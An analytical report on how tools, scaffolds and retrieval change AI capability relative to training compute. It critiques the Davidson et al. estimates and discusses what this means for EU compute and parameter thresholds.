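Ten-point rises on a mathematics test and a trivia test may represent very different amounts of progress, so raw scores are a poor guide to how far tools undermine a compute threshold. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to convert such improvements into training compute, and writers on thresholds still rely on their study. Its estimates for tools range from a factor of 1, meaning no gain, to more than 220, but several of the high figures don't measure what a tool adds.

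### The four steps

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement. For a tool, it takes four steps to calculate:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance without the tool.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute when it has the tool.
3. Estimate C', the training compute with which a model could match that second score without the tool.
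4. Divide C' by C.

Suppose a model trained with 10^23 FLOP scores 40% alone and 55% with a search engine. If similar models need 5 × 10^23 FLOP to score 55% alone, the gain from the search engine is equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute.

The definition assumes "compute-optimal" training, in which the developer chooses the number of parameters and the amount of training text that give the best performance for the compute. It also assumes all the models belong to one family, with the same design and the same kind of data. Otherwise the ratio would include differences unrelated to the tool.

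Davidson and colleagues took scores from the papers that introduced each enhancement rather than running their own experiments. Those papers rarely included results for enough models to carry out step 3, so Davidson and colleagues usually looked for a case where a small model with the enhancement beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain. If a test offered several such pairs, they generally kept the one with the highest ratio.

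This shortcut leaves out step 1, which checks how well the small model did before it had the tool. It therefore counts any advantage the small model already had as a gain from the tool.

The study also estimates how much compute an enhancement requires. It reports the one-time compute for training the model to use the enhancement as a share of the original training compute, and the inference compute for each question as a multiple of what the model would otherwise use.

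### Toolformer

Toolformer builds on GPT-J, an open model that took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23. With its tools, Toolformer nevertheless beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, so

gain > (3.1 × 10^23) ÷ (1.5 × 10^22) ≈ 20.

On question-answering tests, Toolformer beat OPT-66B, which was trained with about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so the gain from tools was worth more than 7 times Toolformer's training compute. On translation, it showed no significant improvement, although one of its tools was a translation system. The gain for a single model therefore ranged from a factor of 1 (no gain) to more than 20, depending on the task.

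The one-time increase in compute of about 0.1% comes from training on roughly 262 million extra tokens. Davidson and colleagues estimate that running the model takes no more compute than before (a factor of 1).

GPT-J and GPT-3 come from different families, which the study lists as a source of error. GPT-3 was also far from compute-optimal. It was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, while GPT-J's training compute implies about 70. Later research showed that large models of GPT-3's generation needed much more text, so a better-balanced model with GPT-3's compute would have performed better. The true gain could therefore be below 20, even though the study presents 20 as a minimum.

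### WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models of three sizes to search the web, follow links, quote passages and write answers with references. They collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people doing this. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

Davidson and colleagues derive two gains from this work. They got the lower one, above 13, by comparing two ways of improving a 13-billion-parameter model that could already browse. Training on eight times as many demonstrations helped more than moving to the 175-billion-parameter model, which took about 13 times the compute.

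But every model in this comparison could browse. The figure of 13 is the value of more practice with the browser, and it could have been the same however much the browser itself added. The trends that Nakano and colleagues report fit this reading. They scored answers with a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer. The score rose by about 0.13 with each doubling of the demonstrations and about 0.09 with each doubling of the parameters. Eight times as many demonstrations is three doublings, which adds about 0.39, and going from 13 to 175 billion parameters is 3.75 doublings, which adds about 0.34. Measuring the value of browsing would have required a GPT-3 model that answered the same questions without a browser.

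The other figure, above 220, does come from comparing models with and without browsing, on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Adding WebGPT's methods to the smallest GPT-3 model, with 760 million parameters, improved answers more than switching to the largest model, which took about 220 times as much compute to train.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is an unusual test because extra training compute hardly helps. The researchers wrote its 817 questions to target the largest GPT-3 model. They tried an initial set on that model, discarded the questions it consistently answered correctly, and kept the other 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more. One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. The answer from the smallest GPT-3 model they tested was only that you smash a mirror, which is true but unhelpful. The largest model's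 answer was seven years of bad luck. Larger models imitate human writing more closely, including its mistakes. In another family of models, the largest was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

Step 3 therefore has no sensible answer here. Nakano and colleagues found that the share of answers that were both true and informative rose with model size for WebGPT but not for plain GPT-3. No known amount of extra training would have brought plain GPT-3 up to WebGPT's level, so the 220 is only the ratio between the largest and smallest models in the comparison. If OpenAI had tested a plain model ten times larger and found it no more truthful, the calculated gain from the same browser would have been more than 2,200.

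The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave true and informative answers to 21% of the questions when Lin and colleagues tested it, and the WebGPT version of that model managed 54%. Browsing was only part of the reason, because the large WebGPT model also wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one that the reward model ranked highest. On ELI5 questions, people preferred answers chosen this way to the same model's single answers 68% of the time. The marking also differed in the comparison behind the 220, since people judged WebGPT's answers and software judged plain GPT-3's.

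Teaching WebGPT to browse took about 0.01% of the compute used for pretraining, and training the reward model took about as much again. Davidson and colleagues put the compute needed to run the model with the browser at 1 times the compute needed without it, which looks much too low. WebGPT could take up to 100 actions per question, and it read a new description of the page before each one. If it took 50 actions and read 1,000 tokens each time, it would process 50,000 tokens before it began to write. Writing 64 answers this way would take 3.2 million tokens.

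### Retrieval fitted to finished models

RETRO lets a developer add retrieval to a model after pre-training. As the model writes, the software finds stored passages that resemble the latest text, and the model uses them to predict what comes next. Davidson and colleagues compared models with and without RETRO on four collections of text, measuring prediction error on three and accuracy on the fourth.

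- On C4, a large collection of web pages, a model with 172 million parameters and retrieval beat one with 1.5 billion, a gain of 8. A 425-million-parameter model beat one with 7.5 billion, a gain of 17.
- On Wikitext103, which consists of Wikipedia articles, the 172-million-parameter model beat the one with 7.5 billion, a gain of 43.
- On Curation Corpus and LAMBADA, retrieval made almost no difference.

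The one-time compute was below 3.3% and the running compute below 1.1. This comparison is the cleanest of the group because all the models had the same design and were trained on 420 billion tokens. Prediction error on C4 also falls steadily as models grow, so step 3 makes sense there. The rise from 8 to 17 doesn't show that retrieval helps larger models more, because both figures depend on which model sizes were available for comparison.

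The gain of 43 is less convincing. Lifland, Becker and Campos point out in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* that the training data contained text very similar to the Wikitext103 test. Retrieval can score very well on such a test by finding near-copies of the answer. For RETRO on an average task, they use a gain of only 2.

The largest RETRO comparison model took only about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP to train, roughly one five-hundredth of the EU threshold. Predicting the next word also differs from the tasks that worry regulators.

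### The LATS agent

LATS is a scaffold that turns a model into an agent. It has the model try several possible next steps, test the code it has written, reflect on failures and continue from the most promising attempt. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but common estimates are 2 × 10^24 FLOP for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimate that LATS is worth more than a tenfold increase in training compute on this benchmark.

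GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of the problems alone and 86.9% with LATS. Lifland and colleagues found four papers that reported GPT-4's unaided score as 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored higher than the first three figures and slightly below the fourth, so whether the gain is worth a more than tenfold increase in training compute depends on which measurement of GPT-4 is right.

LATS needs no extra training, but it runs the model many times. Davidson and colleagues estimated that it uses 80 times as much compute as running the model once, and the LATS developers later confirmed to Lifland and colleagues that the correct figure was about 168. That much compute can help even without a clever scaffold. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 47% of HumanEval problems in one attempt and 92% when it had 100 attempts and only one had to be correct. In practice someone has to pick out the correct attempt,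 though running the code against tests can help.

Davidson and colleagues mention that the agent method LATS gave a gain worth about 400 times as much training compute on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles. GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5, so they assumed that every tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points. LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier agent method, and 10^(39/15) is about 400. They call this estimate very uncertain because they based the trend on only two models, and a line can be drawn through any two data points.

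| Enhancement | Estimated gain | One-time cost | Running cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | 1 to more than 20 | About 0.1% | 1 | Compares different model families |
| WebGPT, more demonstrations | Above 13 | About 0.01% | 1, probably too low | All the models could browse |
| WebGPT with choice among answers | Above 220 | About 0.02% | Many times higher | Larger unaided models barely improved |
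| Retrieval with RETRO | Almost none to 43 | Below 3.3% | Below 1.1 | Small models; near-copies behind the 43 |
| LATS on HumanEval | Above 10 | None | About 168 | GPT-4's score and compute are uncertain |

The evidence best supports a gain equivalent to 2 to 20 times the training compute on tasks that suit the tool, and little or no gain on others. The estimates of 13 and 220 provide almost no evidence about browsing. In their summary of the study, Davidson and colleagues give a typical gain of 5 to 30 times, but that range covers all five kinds of enhancement, including better prompts and training on better data.

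### Why a gain measured once may not carry over

Davidson and colleagues discuss most of these weaknesses themselves, and they trust the general pattern more than any single estimate. They also found that better data can change an estimate a lot. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, had a gain of about 9 on several tests using Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had been trained on too little text for its size. With newer models from Anthropic and different tests, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, which produced a meaningless estimate of 0.05.

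Part of the drop came from the choice of tests, since the newer ones involved less mathematics. Researchers who introduce an enhancement may also pick tests on which it does well, and they are more likely to publish a comparison with larger models if their method performs better.

A gain can also change with the scale of the model. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools, so their gain would have been close to 1. A large model might gain less than a medium-sized one if it already knows what the search engine returns. Gains from changes in model design can also depend on scale. Epoch AI reported in a 2026 essay that switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer that current language models use was worth a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP but 26 at 3 × 10^16. Applying Toolformer's gain to a model at the EU threshold means assuming that it holds across a nearly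 700-fold increase in compute.

If the gain changes with scale, two reasonable definitions of it disagree. Davidson and colleagues ask how much more compute an unaided model would need to match a model with the tool. One could equally ask how much less compute a model with the tool would need to match an unaided one. Suppose that scores rise with training compute as follows:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score without the tool | Score with the tool |
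|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 20 | 30 |
| 10^23 | 30 | 45 |
| 10^24 | 40 | 60 |
| 10^25 | 50 | 75 |

A model trained with 10^23 FLOP scores 30 unaided and 45 with the tool. An unaided model would need about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP to score 45, so the tool is equivalent to a 32-fold increase in training compute. But a model with the tool needs only 10^22 FLOP to score 30, which makes the gain 10-fold. A regulator who wants to lower a threshold to allow for tools needs the second measure, calculated at the threshold itself, because the aim is to find the smallest model that tools could bring up to the level of an unaided model trained with the threshold amount of compute.

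Both definitions are in use. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measures improvements in training methods through experiments on a small version of GPT-2. There, a gain of 2 means a method reaches the same prediction error with half the compute.

The gain is meaningless when a model can't do the task at all without tools. No amount of training lets a model operate laboratory equipment or log in to a server without them. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for many agents. Lifland and colleagues similarly expect GPT-4 with internet access to do better than a far more advanced model without it on tasks that require acting online. Dividing a threshold by the gain is useless in such cases, because no finite gain describes what the tool adds. Some of the abilities that most concern regulators, such as breaking into a computer network, also can't be exercised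 without tools.

### Adding the gains together

A product may combine a search engine, a code interpreter, a scaffold and repeated attempts. Multiplying their gains would probably overstate the total, but Davidson and colleagues found too few studies of combinations to say by how much.

Lifland and colleagues tried to put numbers on this for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment. They wanted to know how much more capable an open or stolen model would become as people invented new enhancements for it. They first reduced the published gains to what they thought an average task would show, which left WebGPT with 8, RETRO with 2 and Toolformer with 7. The three would multiply to 112. But the tools overlap, so they raised the smaller gains to fractional powers:

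8 × 2^0.2 × 7^0.3 ≈ 16.

They chose the exponents by judgement. They did the same for prompts, scaffolds, methods of choosing between answers and better training data, and then combined the five totals with a similar formula. The result grew about tenfold a year between 2020 and 2023. With other exponents that they considered defensible, the growth ranged from fourfold to fortyfold a year.

All three tools together multiply that total by only about 1.4, because the formula gives the smallest category the least weight. The tools category doubled in 14 months, from 8 to 16, which is much slower than tenfold a year.

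The total is also hard to believe. The formula gives a combined gain of about 45,000-fold when applied to Lifland and colleagues' figures for late 2023. GPT-3 with every enhancement would then match an unaided model trained with 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, about 700 times the estimate for GPT-4. Lifland and colleagues doubt that enhancements could ever make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. If they are right, the gain on that task would be less than 10,000-fold. They stress that the forecast contains a lot of guesswork, say that the measure has "serious flaws" and recommend that future work mostly track test scores directly.

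### Later estimates

The most careful recent estimate in the same unit is for reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, puts their gain at about 10, with individual results between 1 and 100. Its method is closer to the original four steps. It fits a curve to the scores of one company's non-reasoning models, then uses the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute such a model would need to match the reasoning model's score. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's o1 had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o.

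The estimate depends on guesses about which models share the same origins. For example, it treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. Because Claude 3.7's extended thinking can be switched off, Epoch AI could separate the effect of that training from the effect of thinking for longer. The two effects were about equal, so if the total gain is a factor of 10, each accounts for a factor of roughly 3. Extended thinking took 10 to 20 times as many output tokens.

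An agent with a search engine usually also thinks for longer. If the agent's total gain were a factor of 10 and longer thinking accounted for a factor of 3, the search engine and scaffold would account for the remaining factor of about 3. If a study compared the agent with a quick unaided answer, its estimate of the gain from tools would be the full factor of 10.

In Epoch AI's 2026 essay, the author's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. If that guess is right, a one-off tenfold gain from tools is worth about a year of better training methods and data. The essay says that existing estimates don't fully capture progress in post-training. It lists only three for that stage, none of which is a new measurement of tools: the 2023 study, the estimate for reasoning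 models and an informal figure from Anthropic of threefold a year.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had AI models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini and tested it with them on 3,900 questions. The best scaffold improved its accuracy by far more than chance could explain, and scaffolds written by stronger models helped more than those GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself. Converting these accuracy gains into training compute would require scores and compute figures for several models in the same family. Nearly all the scaffolds also used a different procedure for each benchmark, so some of the improvement might not carry over to other work.

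There appears to be no published estimate of the compute-equivalent gain from search, code execution or scaffolds for a current model. In June 2026, Goemans and colleagues still relied on the 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues for the size of such gains, and said that specialised data can be worth a 1,000-fold increase in training compute. The closest figure in the 2023 study is 1,700-fold, for further training on scientific papers, measured on a mathematics test. Davidson and colleagues warn that some of their estimates "seem implausibly high".

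### Measuring a current model

Researchers could get a better measurement with an existing method. Davidson and colleagues recommend training several models of one family compute-optimally and testing each with and without the enhancement on benchmarks chosen in advance. Lifland and colleagues add that the code for many enhancements is freely available, so researchers could also test them in combination. For agents, researchers could use a simple agent as the baseline instead of a bare model.

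At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, training four models with 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP would cost less than $800,000 in computing, not counting staff or failed runs. Reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP would still require extrapolating the results tenfold, but that is far less than extrapolating from Toolformer would require. Training a fifth model with 10^25 FLOP would remove the need to extrapolate and cost another $7 million.

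Existing open models would be cheaper, since their developers often publish the parameter and token counts needed to calculate training compute. But many small open models are far from compute-optimal. Qwen3-8B was trained on 4,500 tokens per parameter because its developer wanted a model that was cheap to run. A larger model trained with the same compute would probably do better without tools, so comparing open models of different sizes could produce estimates that are too high, as the early ones were, or too low. Researchers would have to choose models with similar ratios of tokens to parameters, or correct for the difference.

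## Whether retrieval can replace knowledge stored in a model

Retrieval can supply facts that training did not store in a model's parameters, so a small model may answer questions that would otherwise require a much larger model. This matters most for rules that use parameter counts, such as the first criterion in Annex XIII of the AI Act.

### Why rare facts need large models

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of trivia questions right when about 10 documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. To check that the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model with and without the relevant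 documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that had lost many documents.

Larger models recall rare facts better, but the improvement is slow. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose by about the same number of points with each tenfold increase in BLOOM's size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM, to match people who had the relevant text in front of them.

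Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found a similar trend across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The test's 1,400 questions ranged from well known to very obscure, and Li left out any that a model could answer by reasoning. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. By contrast, Li cites evidence that in reasoning, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023.

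Li explains this by the space that facts take up. Earlier experiments found that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The year an institution was founded is about 9 bits of information, so storing it takes at least two to five parameters, however good the training. A method such as long division also takes up space, but a model that has learned it can use it on any number of problems.

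Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, suggest why rare facts are the first to go. A model stores more facts than it has separate room for, so they interfere with one another. Repetition in training makes a fact stand out, and extra parameters reduce the interference. They asked 16 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, scored the references for accuracy and fitted the formula

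quality = σ(α log P + β log S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Model size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality. The fit is consistent with the interference explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Supplying the fact in the input

Kandpal and colleagues also gave models the 300 words of Wikipedia surrounding each answer. Accuracy rose sharply, especially on questions about rare facts, which became easier than questions about common ones. This was a best case, because the researchers had picked out the right passage. But an ordinary keyword search that supplied three paragraphs also improved accuracy at every level of rarity.

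Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) compared Atlas, an 11-billion-parameter model that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and a web crawl, with very large models that had no retrieval. Atlas beat Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on Natural Questions, a set of queries people had typed into a search engine. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scored clearly below two of the other large models.

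| Model | Parameters | Training FLOP | Natural Questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, with retrieval | 11 billion | 3.5 × 10^22 | 42.4% | 47.9% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 35.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 29.9% | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 28.2% | 60.0% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | Not listed | 39.6% | Not listed |

The comparison somewhat favours Atlas, because Izacard and colleagues trained it on the example questions, while the other models only saw the examples in their input. Comparing models of the same size isolates the effect of retrieval better. With 3 billion parameters and 64 examples, a model without retrieval correctly answered 6.5% of the questions in a version of Natural Questions, and one with retrieval answered 45.0%.

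Large models can use documents too. Another team gave Gopher 15 examples and, for each question, 50 passages from Google Search. It scored 38.4% on Natural Questions after running up to 450 times per question. Atlas scored 38.7% with the same examples and the same number of passages. Once both models had documents, Gopher did no better than Atlas on this test, despite having 269 billion more parameters.

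### Enlarging the document store

Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, built a store of 1.4 trillion tokens from web pages, books, scientific papers, code and other sources. They removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test questions so the models couldn't copy the answers. They then connected the store to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

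| Test | Without retrieval | With the full store |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 64.1% | 77.0% |
| Natural Questions | 26.6% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | 45.8% | 49.3% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 36.6% | 39.4% |

On the first two tests, the smaller model needed less than a tenth of the store to beat the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which had no retrieval. On MMLU and MedQA, the smaller model did not beat the larger one even with the full store. Shao and colleagues suspect that these exams require more reasoning, and that the store lacked suitable textbooks and medical papers.

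They also traced performance against training compute, using copies of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo, saved at different points in training. For the same compute, models with retrieval did better, even with the cost of preparing the store included. That cost is small because a retriever with only 177 million parameters reads each document once:

2 × 177 million × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP.

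Training a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 170 times as much as preparing the document store. Even if a law counted that preparation as training, it would amount to only 1/20,000 of the EU threshold.

A much smaller store may provide most of the benefit. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch and gave them stores of up to 20 billion tokens. A store with one token per parameter, or 3 billion tokens for the largest model, typically provided 91% of the largest gain they saw. Shao and colleagues saw no levelling off at 1.4 trillion tokens, but their store was 70 times larger than the largest in the newer study and covered more specialised material, so both results could be right.

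Retrieval helps even when the documents come from the model's own training data, evidently because training leaves the model unable to use much of what it read. In the larger models that Singh and colleagues tested, 72 to 92% of the gain from retrieval remained when the store held only text from that data. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, likewise found that retrieving from standard training datasets improved MMLU results about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute.

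### How well small models use documents

Whether retrieval helps small models more than large ones depends on the measure. Singh and colleagues found that retrieval raised the probability of the right answer more in smaller models, but raised accuracy on multiple-choice tests more in larger ones. If a passage raises the probability of the right answer from 5% to 20% while a wrong answer stays at 30%, the model still gives the wrong answer, so its accuracy doesn't change.

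Pandey (2026) reports the most pessimistic result in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*. Pandey gave small models a passage containing the answer to each question. A 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had previously got wrong. It also gave wrong answers to about 42% of the questions it had previously got right.

These figures probably understate what small models can do. Pandey compressed the models to save memory and required almost exact wording. Accepting partial and wordy answers would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. A bigger problem is that Pandey chose passages by looking for the answer's words in a 2% sample of Wikipedia, so a chosen passage might, for example, mention Paris without saying who died there. Pandey found a matching passage for 76% of the questions. That seems too many for such a small sample if most of the passages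 supported the answer.

Other small models do much better with well-chosen documents. *LMMR* (2026) tested eight models with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters on the multi-article questions in HotpotQA. With the same retriever, Qwen3.5 4B gave exactly the right answer 57% of the time, Granite 4.0 Micro 54% and SmolLM3 21%. Granite and SmolLM3 both have about 3 billion parameters, so parameter count doesn't determine how well a model answers from retrieved documents, although part of the gap between them may come from how they phrase their answers.

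Practice with searching also helps. In *Search From the Start* (2026), a model with 360 million parameters that had learned to search during pre-training averaged 19.4 points on eight sets of factual questions, compared with 7.3 for a model with the same size and training compute but ordinary pre-training.

The evidence from specialised science is closer to what worries regulators. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) reports a test of 250 questions about a type of nuclear fusion research. Retrieval raised the score of the smaller model, Gemma 4, from 34.7 to about 49 points, largely by reducing serious errors, but Gemma 4 still trailed the four best models. Retrieval did not significantly improve the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

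### What a parameter count still measures

If a regulator treated any model with more than 100 billion parameters as a possible systemic risk, Atlas would fall far below the threshold, even though it answered more factual questions correctly than models well above it. A high parameter count still suggests that a model can recall many facts unaided, but a regulator could infer little from a low count about what the model can answer with a document store.

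As training improves, a small model can also match the reasoning of an older, larger one and get its facts from a store.

Training compute is a better guide than parameter count to how well the Pythia and OLMo models use retrieved documents on hard exams. Retrieval barely helped Pythia on MMLU and MedQA, where even the 12-billion-parameter model scored close to chance. It consistently helped OLMo, whose largest model has only 7 billion parameters. By the usual formula, that OLMo model took up to 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to train, compared with about 2.2 × 10^22 for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. OLMo's better training data may also explain part of the difference in how much retrieval helped.

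Li found that total parameters explained 67% of the variation in what mixture-of-experts models knew, while active parameters explained 41%. The training-compute formula counts only active parameters, so training compute can understate how much such a model knows unaided.

A regulator that added the size of the document store to the parameter criterion would still miss the store's contents, which matter more. When Shao and colleagues gave Llama 2 a store of physics and mathematics papers from an online archive, its score on TriviaQA fell from 64.1% to 62.3%. With a store of Wikipedia articles, the score rose to 72.9%. The European Commission would learn more by asking which documents a model can retrieve than by measuring the store's size.

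### Removing dangerous knowledge from training

Developers can try to make a model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works, and whether such a model could still use the material if somebody supplied it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first filtered out documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pre-training documents.

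The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense. They did much worse on biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and no better than guessing on one version of the test. The effect largely persisted after further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, far more than it took to undo earlier safeguards.

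O'Brien and colleagues then wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When they put the relevant abstract in the input, the filtered models performed well despite lacking the knowledge themselves. A separate safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text, made the models worse at using the abstracts. No safeguard worked when an attacker both trained the model further and supplied the documents.

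This is good evidence that removing facts from a model does not remove its ability to use them. It is weaker evidence of danger, because O'Brien and colleagues designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. They also point out that a person with a search tool could read the same documents without a model. The experiment did not test questions whose answers were spread across many papers.

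The filtered and unfiltered models have the same number of parameters and used the same amount of training compute, about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Neither figure shows whether a model contains dangerous knowledge, or whether a filtered model can retrieve that knowledge from a document store.

### Collections that developers cannot test

Developers usually can't test a model with classified files or another company's internal records. Goemans and colleagues expect governments to combine such material with AI models more often, citing the growing number of partnerships between AI companies and national security bodies. Even if a developer tests a model jointly with one of these bodies, it may learn little about what the model could do with another body's collection, because the collections differ so much.

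How much a secret collection adds to a model's dangerous capabilities depends on what it contains. A collection of undisclosed software flaws could add a great deal, because no model could have learned about those flaws from public text and rediscovering them through reasoning might take a long time. A company's private sales records would probably add nothing dangerous. Criminals can also steal restricted collections, so the holders are not always organisations that a government can supervise.

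A developer could roughly estimate the effect by using harmless documents instead. For example, it could test the model on specialist papers published after training ended, first without the papers and then with them. The model cannot have memorised their contents, so the improvement would show how well it uses unfamiliar technical material, but not how dangerous any particular secret is.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave sensitive material out of a model's training and keep it in a database that only trusted users can reach. A vaccine researcher might have access, for example, but an anonymous customer would not. This works only if the company runs the model and controls the database, because anyone who obtained the documents could give them to an open model.

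### Which dangers depend on facts and which on skill

A document store can supply a fact only if the search finds the right document. When Shao and colleagues used the known answers to pick the best passages, scores on factual questions rose well above those from ordinary search. Singh and colleagues found that queries written with the answer in mind helped on knowledge-heavy tests and made little difference on others. Real users don't have the answer, so a larger store cannot replace a model's ability to predict what to search for.

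The model also has to ignore passages that are irrelevant or wrong. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) reports that further training helped small models cope with partly irrelevant documents. With good retrieval, they performed nearly as well as larger systems on questions that required answers with citations, but they remained weaker at complex reasoning and in unfamiliar fields.

Dangerous tasks combine these elements in different proportions. The division below is an inference from these experiments, which mostly used short questions, not a measurement of the tasks themselves.

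| Dangerous capability | What documents can supply | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining published but obscure science | Nearly all the facts | Find and read the right papers |
| Guiding difficult laboratory work | Written methods | Work out why something failed, often from experience that nobody wrote down |
| Exploiting known software flaws | Descriptions of the flaws | Adapt them to a particular target |
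| Finding new software flaws | The program's code and manuals | Recognise an error that no document describes |
| Targeted fraud | Personal details about the victim | Write convincingly and respond to the victim |
| Running a long operation alone | Instructions and background | Plan, notice mistakes and recover from them |

A parameter threshold is most likely to miss the first of these capabilities, because a small model can retrieve the facts from a document store and needs only modest skill to use them. Finding new software flaws and running long operations depend more on skill, so a document store alone is unlikely to make a weak model match a strong one. Other tools may matter more for these tasks, since a model that can run programs can test its ideas.

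## Whether search and code execution bring small models level with large ones

A small model with a search engine and a code interpreter can outscore a large model without them. But if the large model gets the same tools, its lead can be wider than when neither model had them. These invented scores show how.

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, trained with 10^24 FLOP | 20% | 45% |
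| Large model, trained with 10^25 FLOP | 40% | 75% |
| Gap | 20 points | 30 points |

Suppose lawmakers set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP because a score of 40% worried them. The small model now scores 45% even though its training compute is below the threshold. Critics of compute thresholds can therefore cite the table, but so can defenders, because the large model is still ahead and its lead has grown.

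If scores with tools rise by 30 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, a model with tools reaches 40% at about 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A regulator worried about the 40% level should therefore lower the threshold almost 15-fold.

Tools substitute for training compute when they narrow the gap between models. In the table they widen it, which means they multiply the effect of training compute instead. But the comparison can depend on how gains are measured. The small model gained more in proportion to its original score, which more than doubled, while the large model's score rose by 88%. The large model gained more when measured by failures, because the tools removed 58% of its failures and 31% of the small model's.

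### Access to a browser and practice with it

The early evidence mostly concerns single models. Epoch AI's 2025 chart compares o3 with and without tools, so it can't show whether a smaller model would have gained more or less from them. OpenAI had also trained o3 to use tools, so the model's training compute already includes that training.

OpenAI's BrowseComp paper (2025) comes closer to separating the effect of having a tool from the effect of being trained to use it. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find online but easy to check. Giving GPT-4o a browser added little to its score, while Deep Research, which runs on a model that OpenAI trained to browse, did far better.

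GPT-4o did poorly partly because of how the questions were chosen. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), BrowseComp's creators confirmed that ChatGPT could not solve the questions, with or without browsing. They also checked the questions against an early version of Deep Research, so the selection did not obviously favour the finished version. But Deep Research also works on each question for much longer, so practice can't explain all of its lead.

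If practice with tools matters most, the EU is right to include that training in its compute total, but the total is a poor guide to capability because a little training in tool use can have a large effect.

### Two sizes of the same model

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) contains a table like the invented one, but with real figures. It covers the two open models that Ruiloba Portilla compared. OpenAI used about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train the larger model and about 5.5 × 10^23 to train the smaller. It trained both to browse the web, run Python and call other software. Users can set either model's effort to low, medium or high, and the model reasons for longer at higher settings.

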